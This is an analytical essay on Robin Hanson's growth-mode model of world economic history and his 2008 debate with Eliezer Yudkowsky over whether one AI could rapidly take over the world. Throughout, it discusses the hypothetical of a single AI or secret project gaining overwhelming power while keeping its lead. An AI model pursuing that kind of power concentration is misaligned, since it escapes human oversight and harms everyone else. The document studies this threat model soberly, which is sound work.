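# Robin Hanson's growth-mode argument against a local AI takeover

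## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008

In his growth-mode argument, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tries to forecast the effects of machine intelligence from the record of world economic growth. He reads that record as a short series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grew at a roughly constant rate. The modes so far are foraging, farming and industry, in that order, each with far faster growth than the one before. He thinks machine intelligence could start another. He expects its gains to spread through the world economy as those from farming and industry did, so in 2008 he judged it very unlikely that one AI would take over the world.

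Hanson's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote about how an AI might improve its own design, and about how its makers could give it goals that are safe for people. Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 and covered the errors people make in forming beliefs. It had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. They argued about AI there from June to December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the later and larger part of the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities.

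Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether machine intelligence would arrive as one system that suddenly overpowers the world or as a speedup that the whole economy shares. In 2011 they held a live debate on the statement that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs (Hanson 2011, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Yudkowsky argued for the statement and Hanson argued against it.

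Hanson had earlier posed the same question about a business plan. He imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools good for improving one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. The local takeover scenario replaces the company with one AI, or one small project, that grows from negligible to world-dominating power while the rest of the economy falls behind.

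### The two estimates and the common ground

Hanson put numbers on the disagreement in a post of 18 November 2008, "Setting the Stage". He estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10%. Yudkowsky's reply, as the book prints it, did not address the second figure and credited the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Hanson attached no date to either number, so they are more useful for showing how far apart the two men were, a factor of ten or more, than as forecasts to be scored.

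"Hand-coded" here means that programmers design the AI directly. The alternative both men took seriously was brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Hanson expected emulation to come first, in roughly two to six decades based on trends at the time, while Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI to come first. Hanson called this a modest disagreement.

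Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it was already well worth considering, and that it would more likely than not appear within a century. Both also thought that some people should be working on how to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Hanson supported this work even though he put the chance of a local takeover below 1%. He also granted that long-term historical trends, which his own argument relies on, are suggestive of future events "but not strongly so", and that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy.

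Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI could become far more powerful than its competitors, not about whether it would be malevolent. Hanson had listed the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the others, and titled the list "Friendliness Factors." Yudkowsky objected that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title, because a mind stronger than every other might still harm nobody. Hanson's argument from growth history concerns only an AI's power, not its motives.

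On 10 December, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that goes from unimportant to world-beating in roughly a week. He measured capability by something like economic output. By that measure, the world is about as capable as ten billion people, so an AI that starts out less capable than one person would have to become about ten billion times as capable as one person to overpower it. Yudkowsky did not accept this as his timetable. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold that would give it nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and further growth after that.

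The next day Yudkowsky added that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument as well as a one-week takeoff. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. This exchange was less about speed than about whether one project could stay ahead of everyone else, and isolated from them, for long enough.

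### Growth rates and how to measure them

World product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Hanson put it at about $50 trillion in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. At a constant growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g. Hanson's round figure for the industrial era is a doubling every 15 years, which means growth of about 4.6% a year. For the farming era he gives 900 years, or less than 0.1% a year.

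In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason to expect human populations to grow this way. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists, so doubling the population doubles the rate of technological progress. If technology limits how many people the land can feed, the growth rate of population must then be proportional to population. Kremer's figures fit this loosely for most of history. Population grew about 0.005% a year around 10,000 BC, when there were some 4 million people, and about 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were over 3 billion.

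If two economies, one growing exponentially and the other hyperbolically, both have size 1 in year 0 and take 100 years to double for the first time, the exponential one will take 100 years for every later doubling. The hyperbolic one's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

| Size of economy | Exponential growth: year | Hyperbolic growth: year |
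|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |

The waits in the right-hand column are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, and their sum never exceeds 200 years, so the hyperbolic economy reaches infinite size in year 200. No real economy can do that, which means a hyperbolic curve must stop describing a real economy before the date when the curve reaches infinity.

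In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, describes this prediction and notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. Hanson's growth modes are exponential, so his model has no such date. The growth rate stays steady within a mode, and the large changes come in the rare transitions from one mode to the next.

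### Why population stands in for output

Hanson's history of world product begins with foragers, long before anyone collected such figures. The estimates of world income he could draw on, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, began in 1820. For earlier periods, economists work from population. When farmers before about 1800 found a way to grow more food, more of their children survived, and the larger population consumed most of the gain. Income per person drifted back towards subsistence, the least that people can live on. Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. Because better technology mostly increased the number of people rather than their incomes, population is a fair guide to how much the world produced in those periods.

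The economic historian Brad DeLong built the series that Hanson used. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, estimated that world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800, while annual income per person rose from $93 to $195 in 1990 dollars. World product therefore doubled almost nine times, and population growth accounted for nearly eight of those doublings. After 1800, income per person grew faster than population. By 2000, population had risen sevenfold, while income per person had risen more than thirtyfold on De Long's preferred measure, which includes a large allowance for new kinds of goods, and more than eightfold without it. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, a set of lecture notes for graduate students, still gives the Malthusian account, in which better technology in the agrarian age led to more people rather than better lives.

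The early incomes in this series are not independent evidence, because De Long inferred them from population growth. He noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War population grew faster when incomes were higher, and he used that relation to estimate earlier incomes. His figures for ancient output therefore depend on population data for both the number of people and their average income. The broad picture depends little on these inferred incomes. If one instead holds income flat at $115 until 1500, as De Long did in an alternative series, world product grows about 410-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, against about 470-fold in the preferred one. The population estimates are a bigger worry. De Long found that nearly all the published estimates lie close together, but warned that agreement among them does not make them correct.

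In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson preferred world product to population as a measure of growth because it also reflects the last two centuries, when wealth grew faster than population. But for the foraging and farming modes, the growth he measured is mostly growth in the number of foragers and farmers.

### The argument in three steps

Hanson set out the growth pattern, and what he inferred from it about who gains, in *Outside View of Singularity*, a short post of 20 June 2008. He made the case for machine intelligence as the cause of the next speedup in the IEEE Spectrum article of the same month. An outside view is a forecast that starts from the statistics of similar past cases and leaves the details of the present case aside. "Singularity" is his word for a transition between growth modes. Together the two pieces give an argument in three steps:

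1. The long history of growth is a series of steady modes, with rare and sudden transitions to faster ones.
2. Another transition may come, perhaps within a century, and machine intelligence could be what sets it off.
3. The gains from it would spread widely, because early adopters seem to have gained less of an advantage over everyone else with each new mode.

Hanson supported the second step with a mechanism as well as a pattern. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he pointed out that wages take about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so only something that could replace or greatly improve human labour could speed up the whole economy. Machines that do most mental work as well as people would qualify, even if they were no more intelligent than a person. Factories could make them much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. The machines would get cheaper as computing did,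 and a growing economy would invest more in improving them. If the next jump in growth were as large as the last two, world product would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month.

It also leaves open who ends up with the output. Suppose the world economy has size 100 and one AI project accounts for 1 of that. If all output, including the project's, doubles each month, after ten months the world is about a thousand times richer and the project still has 1% of it. If instead only the project's output doubles each month while everyone else's grows at the old industrial pace, after ten months the project has size 1,024 and the rest of the world about 103, so the project has about 91% of the total. In the tenth month world product grows by 100% in the first case and 83% in the second, so an economist who saw only the monthly total could hardly tell a shared boom from a local takeover.

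Hanson therefore expected fast growth but denied the separate claim that there would be a local takeover. In the article where he forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, he mentioned a single machine taking over the world only as something that "a few even imagine". In a blog post the same month, he concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

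Hanson was much surer that a single AI would not suddenly take over than that the historical growth pattern would continue. In November, Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials did not continue. Hanson put the probability that it would not continue roughly as it had at between a quarter and a half. That same day, he put the probability of a sudden takeover by a single AI at under 1%. Both estimates can hold only if a takeover is unlikely even when the pattern breaks, which the growth series alone cannot establish. The chance of a takeover in that case must be below 4% if the pattern has a one-in-four chance of breaking, and below 2% if the chance is one in two.

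## 1998 to 2000: Hanson fits growth modes to two million years of world product

Hanson (1998) announced the growth-mode model on 5 June in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a four-sentence message to a mailing list. He wrote that the economy had doubled every 15 years for about a century. If the past was any guide, a faster mode might begin within about half a century, and the economy would then take from one month to four years to double.

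The paper behind the message, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, is first dated 11 September 1998. Hanson revised it in March, April, May, October and December 2000. He changed the prehistoric data in April. Over the two years, his forecast went from months or years to weeks and then to days. The 3 May 2000 version contains both of his fitted models and the forecasts he drew from them.

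Other writers had described history as a series of stages, and a few had drawn exponential curves beside population data, but Hanson knew of nobody who had formally fitted a sequence of exponentials to the long-run record. Roodman noted in an article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that Hanson was the first to study economic output, not just population, over so long a span.

### The 54 data points

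Hanson used De Long's preferred series of world product from 10,000 BC onwards. De Long's three earlier figures, for one million BC, 300,000 BC and 25,000 BC, traced back to a single 1960 article by Edward Deevey. In the May 2000 text, Hanson called them forty-year-old speculations and replaced them with two newer estimates. John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive around two million BC. Kenneth Weiss had estimated a population of about half a million at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson entered this figure at 750,000 BC. He expressed each of the resulting 54 data points as the number of people that year's output could have supported at subsistence.

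Only two of the 54 points lie before 10,000 BC, and they alone almost determine the growth rate of the foraging mode. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years if they are spread evenly over 1.99 million years. At this pace there would have been about 430,000 people in 750,000 BC, close to Weiss's half million. But nobody had observed steady growth over those two million years, and Hawks and colleagues had said only that they could not reject it.

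The new data also changed the number of modes. Finney's mailing-list reply, *Re* (2000), quotes the fitted values from the March draft, when Hanson apparently still used the older prehistoric figures. That draft had two slow modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years in one of its two models. With the new data, Hanson needed only one mode before farming, with a doubling time between those two. The fitted values for farming and industry hardly changed. The farming and industry modes are therefore fairly robust to the choice of prehistoric data, but the claim that foraging was a single mode depends on it.

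Hanson added one more series for comparison, the size of the largest animal brains. Over the last 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to body volume raised to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million years. These rates imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years, or about 16 times in all. Hanson acknowledged that brain size is not world product, but he included it because he thought human economic growth could not start until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. He later used it as an extra precedent in his forecasts.

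### Adding four exponentials together

The simpler of Hanson's two models treats world product as a sum of exponentials, one for each mode, each growing at its own constant rate. A slow term that starts large dominates until a faster term that starts tiny overtakes it. Each term has two adjustable numbers, its doubling time and its size at some date, so a model with four terms has eight. Hanson chose the eight values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, which makes an error of a factor of two count the same in prehistory as in 1990.

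His best fit in the May 2000 text was:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest term | Speedup over the mode before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times (over brain growth) | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | more than 6.3 |

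The last column compares world product at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then. Industry's figure is a minimum because its period had not ended.

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for this model. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, though a simple hyperbola has far fewer parameters. These percentages are useful for comparing the curves, but they cannot be typical errors in world product itself. A steady growth curve through De Long's figures for the years 1 and 1000 overshoots his figure for the year 500 by 28%, and several neighbouring dates show similar gaps. Hanson presumably measured the errors on some logarithmic scale. He attributed most of them to rises and falls lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out.

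Unlike the terms for hunting, farming and industry, the term with a 58-year doubling time matches no familiar stage of history. Hanson thought it was needed only to fit a slow transition. When terms are simply added together, the overall growth rate goes from 10% to 90% of the way between the old rate and the new one while the new term doubles about six times. With a 15-year doubling time, that takes about a century, but in De Long's series the change took roughly two and a half centuries. Between 1700 and 1750, world product was already growing fast enough to double every 137 years, far faster than in the farming era as a whole, and it reached a 15-year doubling time only after 1950. Three terms cannot reproduce so long an acceleration, and when Hanson tried three, the fit was visibly much worse.

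### Joining the modes with a CES formula

Hanson's other model lets the data determine how sharp each transition is. It replaces the plain sum with a CES combination, a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's term, y is the new mode's term, and the power a sets the sharpness of the transition:

- At a = 1 the formula is x + y, the plain sum.
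- As a goes to infinity, C becomes whichever of x and y is larger, so growth switches to the faster rate in an instant.
- As a goes to 0, the transition becomes infinitely slow. Hanson described a = 0 as the product of x and y, in which the two growth rates simply add. Strictly, the formula has no value at a = 0. As a shrinks towards 0, the growth rate settles halfway between the two modes' rates.

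To join three modes, Hanson combined hunting with farming and then combined the result with industry. Three terms with two numbers each, plus two powers, again make eight adjustable numbers. The average error was 1.7%, and the total squared error was 8.5% smaller than for the sum of four exponentials. Hanson preferred this model, for which the May 2000 text gives these values:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part | Speedup over the mode before | Doublings of world product | Transition power |
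|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times (over brain growth) | 8.9 | none fitted |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). The larger a is, the more sharply this weight rises from near 0 to near 1 once y begins to catch up with x. For the weight to go from 10% to 90%, the new mode has to double about 6.3/a times. For farming, with a power of 2.4, that is fewer than three doublings, or about 2,400 years. For industry, with a power of 0.094, it is 67 doublings, or about 430 years. Industry's transition therefore took fewer years than farming's but was far more gradual relative to the new mode's growth rate.

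With these values the formula follows the long acceleration quite well without a 58-year term:

| Period | Doubling time in De Long's series | Doubling time from the CES fit, mid-period |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750 | 137 years | 120 years |
| 1750–1800 | 112 years | 78 years |
| 1800–1850 | 48 years | 50 years |
| 1850–1900 | 31 years | 33 years |
| 1900–1950 | 26 years | 23 years |
| 1950–2000 | 15 years | 16 years |

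Hanson read the powers as evidence about how the old and new ways of living affected each other. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting, and the transition was sharp. Farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming, which made the transition gradual. This account is plausible, but the gradual transition to industry could have another explanation. Countries industrialised at different times, so the world total would look gradual even if the change within each country had been abrupt.

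In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson dropped the contrast between the two transitions and assumed that farming had arrived about as smoothly as industry. He expected growth to have accelerated from around 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed about 5,000 years ago. As support, he cited archaeological finds suggesting that stone-tipped spears and village life had older and more gradual origins than researchers had thought. The transition he expected lasted about 95,000 years, whereas most of the change in the 2000 fit takes 2,400 years. With so few data points before farming, the power of 2.4 is weak evidence of how smoothly farming arrived.

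### An industrial mode that arrives in 2020

The CES fit in the March 2000 draft gave 2019 as the date when industry becomes the larger part. Finney at first took this for a misprint and asked whether agriculture could really still be producing more than industry. Hanson conceded in the May text that the date only made sense if much of the non-farming economy belonged to the "old" mode, and he took this as a reason not to read the two modes literally as farming and industry.

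The odd date comes from the formula. At a power of 0.094, it treats its terms as strongly complementary, so two equal terms make a total about 1,600 times as large as either, compared with twice as large in a plain sum. The industry term can therefore raise world product enormously while it is still the smaller of the two. By 2000 it had raised world product to nearly 600 times (the 9.2 doublings in the table) what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

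Finney also doubted the 6.3-year doubling time, since the Dow Jones index of American share prices had taken more like 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. His doubt was reasonable, because doubling every 6.3 years means growing 11.6% a year, about twice the fastest growth in De Long's series, 5.9% a year in the 1960s. Hanson argued that the world was in the middle of a long, slow transition and had not yet reached the new mode's full speed. The 6.3-year figure is thus an extrapolation, but Hanson's forecast for the next mode starts from it.

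### Why a faster mode waits for a larger economy

Hanson asked why the economy had not started growing faster earlier if it was capable of doing so. The simplest answer he found in the economics literature was a minimum scale, meaning that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant, people discover new modes by chance, and a larger economy makes more attempts. Either way, a transition should come when world product reaches roughly some particular level, which is a reason to measure the length of a mode in doublings of world product instead of years.

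Hanson also described how a new growth mode takes over. At any time, some activities are growing much faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing activity changes the economy so deeply that the whole economy speeds up to match it. One can picture the new mode as a small sector of the old economy that keeps its own, faster growth rate even after it has become most of the total. The fit cannot show whether that sector is one firm, one country or a way of working that everybody copies.

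An observer might detect a new growth mode early by looking for something small that is already growing as fast as the whole economy later will. Hanson suggested that science had been such a sign for industry. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. Important discoveries had doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. He thought the similarity between these rates and the economy's later growth rate suggested, "though only weakly", that industrial growth came from a new way of creating and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. As a possible sign of the next mode, he pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected desktop computers to match the raw computing power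 of a human brain around the mid-2020s and then to replace most human labour.

### From 6.3 years to about two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the speedup between modes and the number of times world product doubles within a mode both vary without following a trend. Under this assumption, each past value is a sample of what might happen next.

For the speed of the next mode, the calculation is a division. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by each of the three past speedups in the CES fit gives:

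- 1.3 weeks, if the next speedup matches the one from hunting to farming (246 times)
- 2.1 weeks, if it matches the one from brain growth to hunting (about 152 times)
- 2.3 weeks, if it matches the one from farming to industry (144 times)

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from only three samples that happen to lie close together, one of which compares animal brains with human numbers. The sum of exponentials gives a much wider range because it splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller jumps. Its four speedups imply a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. This is close to the range of one month to four years in the 1998 message.

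The estimate also depends on the prehistoric data. In the CES fit that Finney quoted from March 2000, the jump between the two slow early modes was only about tenfold. If the next jump were the same size, the next doubling time would be about seven months. The choice of 6.3 years as industry's doubling time matters less. With the observed 15 years used throughout, the step from farming to industry was only about 60-fold, and the same three precedents give a next doubling time of between 3 and 13 weeks.

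The date of the next transition is much less certain. Hanson obtained different sample dates depending on the model and on what he counted:

| Model and what is counted | If industry lasts as long as farming | As long as hunting | As long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, doublings of world product | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of world product | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
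| CES, doublings of the mode's own term | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

The sum of exponentials also gave a date of 1963, from the short unnamed mode, so three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them. In the CES fit, industry had produced more doublings of world product by 2000 than either farming or hunting had, although by the same fit it would not become the larger part until 2020. Counting the doublings of the mode's own term avoids this oddity because the count starts in 2020. For example, the farming term doubled 7.6 times between 4856 BC and 2020, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each, counted from 2020, end in 2067. The dates in the bottom row are therefore later only because the counting rule changed.

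Hanson gave no strong reason why the two quantities should stay similar from one transition to the next, beyond the apparent regularity of the few cases. Holden Karnofsky raised this point in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, where he saw no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in timing or speed, but considered the extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

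Hanson also worked out how such a transition would look to people living through it. He gave the new mode a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same gradual transition power as industry, and assumed that its effects would first be noticeable in 2041. The economy's growth rate would rise that year by 6% of its previous value, after rising by less than 0.4% the year before. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040. The transition is gradual when measured in doublings, but 67 doublings of 2.3 weeks take only three years, so people watching growth statistics would get a few years' warning at most.

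Hanson doubted that such growth could last. Even a "slow" new mode that doubled every two years for twenty doublings would be over in forty years. He expected the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the transition at most.

### Forecasting the twentieth century from data up to 1900

To test how reliable such forecasts were, Hanson refitted both models to only the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next century with what happened. In De Long's preferred series, world product grew by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials forecast a factor of 35, and the CES model forecast a factor of 22.

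Both forecasts beat a simple extrapolation because both models extended the acceleration already present in the data. World product had grown 2.7% a year between 1875 and 1900, and a century at that rate would have multiplied it by only 14. The CES model, which Hanson preferred, did worse than the other because, with data only to 1900, it put industry's transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data. Hanson concluded that the model's estimates of growth rates were more reliable than its estimates of timing.

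The factor of 37 depends on a judgement by De Long. He multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods, and called the figure somewhat arbitrary. Without the allowance, world product grew about 19-fold in the twentieth century. The close match between 35 and 37 therefore depends on one particular way of valuing new goods. The CES model's 22 is not necessarily the better forecast, however, because about half of the allowance falls in the nineteenth century and so affects the data to which both models were fitted. Finney wrote that he was alarmed to learn of the allowance, and Hanson's March draft included a comparison with the series that leaves it out.

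A larger limit of the test is that the move to industry was well under way in 1900, so the models only had to follow an acceleration already visible in the data. Forecasting the next mode means predicting a transition that has not begun.

Hanson's fitted values allow a rough check of that harder task. Suppose a forecaster late in the farming era had known about brain growth, hunting and farming, and had applied the same rule. From the two earlier speedups, the forecaster would have expected the next mode to double every 3.7 or 6 years, which is near the 6.3 years in the CES fit but well below the 15 years that economists have observed. If the forecaster had also assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting had, they would have expected industry to become the larger part around the year 3200, about 1,200 years later than in the fit. In this one case too, the rule does much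 better on speed than on timing.

### How strongly Hanson stated the conclusion

Hanson's confidence varied from version to version. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) announced the March revision as a paper in which he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. He was more careful in the draft itself. In the passage that Finney quoted, he called the data questionable, the model "vastly oversimplified" and the predictions perhaps too fantastic to believe. When he replaced the prehistoric data in April, Hanson (2000) said in *Re* that a mode with a doubling time of weeks was likely within a century, and called this a "fantastic and radical prediction".

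In the May text, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within the next century if history is a series of exponential modes and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. The version that Cold Takes quotes has "could see" instead, and changes the doubling time to "roughly two weeks or less". In the December 2000 abstract, Hanson was more cautious about whether a new mode would come, but predicted that it would be faster. He wrote that each mode had enlarged world product by a factor of a few hundred and had grown a hundred times faster than the one before, which "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

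In his later blog post, Hanson still expected a change within a century or so to an economy that doubles every month or faster. He still had reservations too, calling the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

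## June 2008: Hanson infers that no single AI would take over

Hanson's growth model forecasts how fast the world economy might grow, but not who would own the output. In June 2008, he presented the forecast to general readers in an IEEE Spectrum article and took up the question of ownership in two blog posts. In *History of Transition Inequality*, posted on 19 June, he looked at how much the groups that started earlier growth modes had gained over everyone else. The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he gave three reasons for the pattern he had found and inferred that no single AI would take over.

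### A doubling time of a week to a month

In the magazine article, Hanson put the speedup at about 250 times for the step to farming and 60 times for the step to industry. He used these figures to forecast that the economy would soon double every week to every month.

The forecast does not quite follow from those speedups. With the 15-year doubling time that Hanson gave for industry, they give three weeks to three months. One can get close to his range only by starting from the 6.3 years in his CES fit, which gives about nine days to five and a half weeks. That calculation mixes two sets of figures, because the speedup of 60 assumes 15 years. In a 2022 post, *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson forecast a doubling time of a few weeks to a few months, which agrees with the 15-year figure.

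Which of these growth rates is right affects whether one project could take over. A project with a three-month lead is one doubling ahead of its rivals if the doubling time is three months, but thirteen doublings ahead, a factor of about 8,000, if the doubling time is a week.

Hanson also wrote that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, measured in doublings, the economy would start to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. In the two years after that, it might grow a millionfold. A change as sharp as the arrival of farming would be even more sudden.

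He again counted doublings to estimate when the next transition would come. Judging by hunting and farming, it looked overdue, while the record of animal brains suggested it was due by about 2075. Industry had doubled the economy ten times and brains had doubled 16 times, so the 2075 date requires six more doublings. That is one every 11 years on average, which assumes that growth keeps accelerating. At a steady 15 years per doubling, the sixteenth would come in about 2098.

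### Why machines that replace workers could cause the jump

Hanson did not expect a single brilliant invention to speed up the whole economy. He thought that most useful innovation consists of small improvements by the people who build and use things, and that even a large improvement to one part of a system usually improves the whole only a little. Because the world economy has more parts than any other human system, he expected it to grow the most smoothly. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which would mainly make capital for manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy at the time.

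Human labour was the exception, because nearly every activity needs it. To explain how machines could replace it abruptly, Hanson pictured all tasks as a landscape. The high ground holds the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines, such as gourmet cooking, and the tasks that machines do best lie under water. As machines get cheaper or better, the water rises. Machines take over the newly flooded tasks, which lowers the wages of the people who did them, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable because machines now do the work around them well. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the wages of machinists and car designers. Hanson thought that the gains had so far outweighed the losses.

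The balance could change if the water reached a wide plateau, where many jobs lie at almost the same height. A small further rise would then flood them all, so steady progress in machines could produce a sudden change in the economy. Hanson expected such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines were brain emulations, since an emulated person would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a real one. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

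Hanson expected several effects to speed up growth once machines had replaced most workers, but he put a number only on the faster production of workers. This could double or quadruple the growth rate, cutting the doubling time to between four and eight years. If the economy then grew as fast as computer hardware had been improving, it would double every one to two years. Nearly all the further speedup needed to reach a doubling time of a month would have to come from the feedback between growth and better computers, whose size he did not estimate. The mechanism therefore makes much faster growth plausible, but the figure of a week to a month comes from the historical pattern.

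Because the mechanism doesn't require machines smarter than people, this kind of growth explosion could have millions of participants from the start.

### What earlier first movers gained

In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson compared the earlier transitions to judge how unequal the next one might be. He usually measured inequality by how much of the later population descended from the group that started the new mode.

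He began with multicellular life. One lineage, probably tiny at first, soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth, "if not the mass". Over the next half billion years, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 30 million years. A species lasted about one to twenty million years, so most died out before the largest brains had doubled.

Hanson did not know how large the first group of early humans with the crucial brain change had been. He pointed to bottlenecks in the human past, when at most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone alive now. Later waves of migrants out of Africa seemed to have almost completely displaced earlier ones, and groups of about seventy people had apparently colonised both Polynesia and the New World.

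These human examples are not all evidence of the same thing. The replacement of one wave of migrants by another may show how much advantage an innovation gave, but a population bottleneck shows only that few lineages survived, not why. Polynesia's founders have many descendants because they settled empty islands, where they had no competitors, so their success is not evidence of how easily a group with a new way of living displaces its neighbours.

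Farming is the first case with figures for both winners and losers. Hanson wrote that in Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20% to 50% of the population after the transition came from invading farmers and the rest from people who already lived there. The locals had learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive. Later research on ancient populations is relevant to these figures, but in 2008 they were Hanson's clearest evidence that a new growth mode could spread by imitation as well as by replacement.

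For industry, he estimated that Western Europe held about 18% of world population in 1500 and about 4% in 2008. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 descended from the Western Europeans of 1500, so he concluded that starting the Industrial Revolution had gained them "less than a relative factor of 2.5" in descendants.

The limit should be slightly higher than 2.5, because a rise from 18% to 50% is a factor of about 2.8, while a factor of 2.5 would put the present share at 45%. If "relative" means relative to everyone else, the limit is about 4.6, because the ratio of Western Europeans to other people would have risen from 18 to 82 in 1500 to 50 to 50 today. None of these figures comes near the dominance of early multicellular life, so Hanson's pattern still holds after the correction. But 1500 is more than two centuries before industry, and some of the gain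 since then came from the European settlement of the Americas, which began before there were factories.

It is harder to show that the advantage shrank between farming and industry. Hanson gave the farmers' share of the later population but not their share before they spread, so we cannot calculate how much they gained. If they ended as 30% of the people in a region, their share would have grown 15-fold from a start of 2%, but only doubled from a start of 15%. For industry he gave a starting share, but it was that of a whole subcontinent. Starting from such a large group makes the measured advantage smaller, because a group that begins with 18% of the world cannot increase its share more than about 5.6-fold.

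Measuring gains by descent also leaves out wealth, and Hanson conceded in the same post that Western Europeans had gained more in GDP than in descendants. This omission is serious for a forecast about AI because a local takeover would mean that one project controls most of the world's resources, which could happen while everyone else's descendants were still alive.

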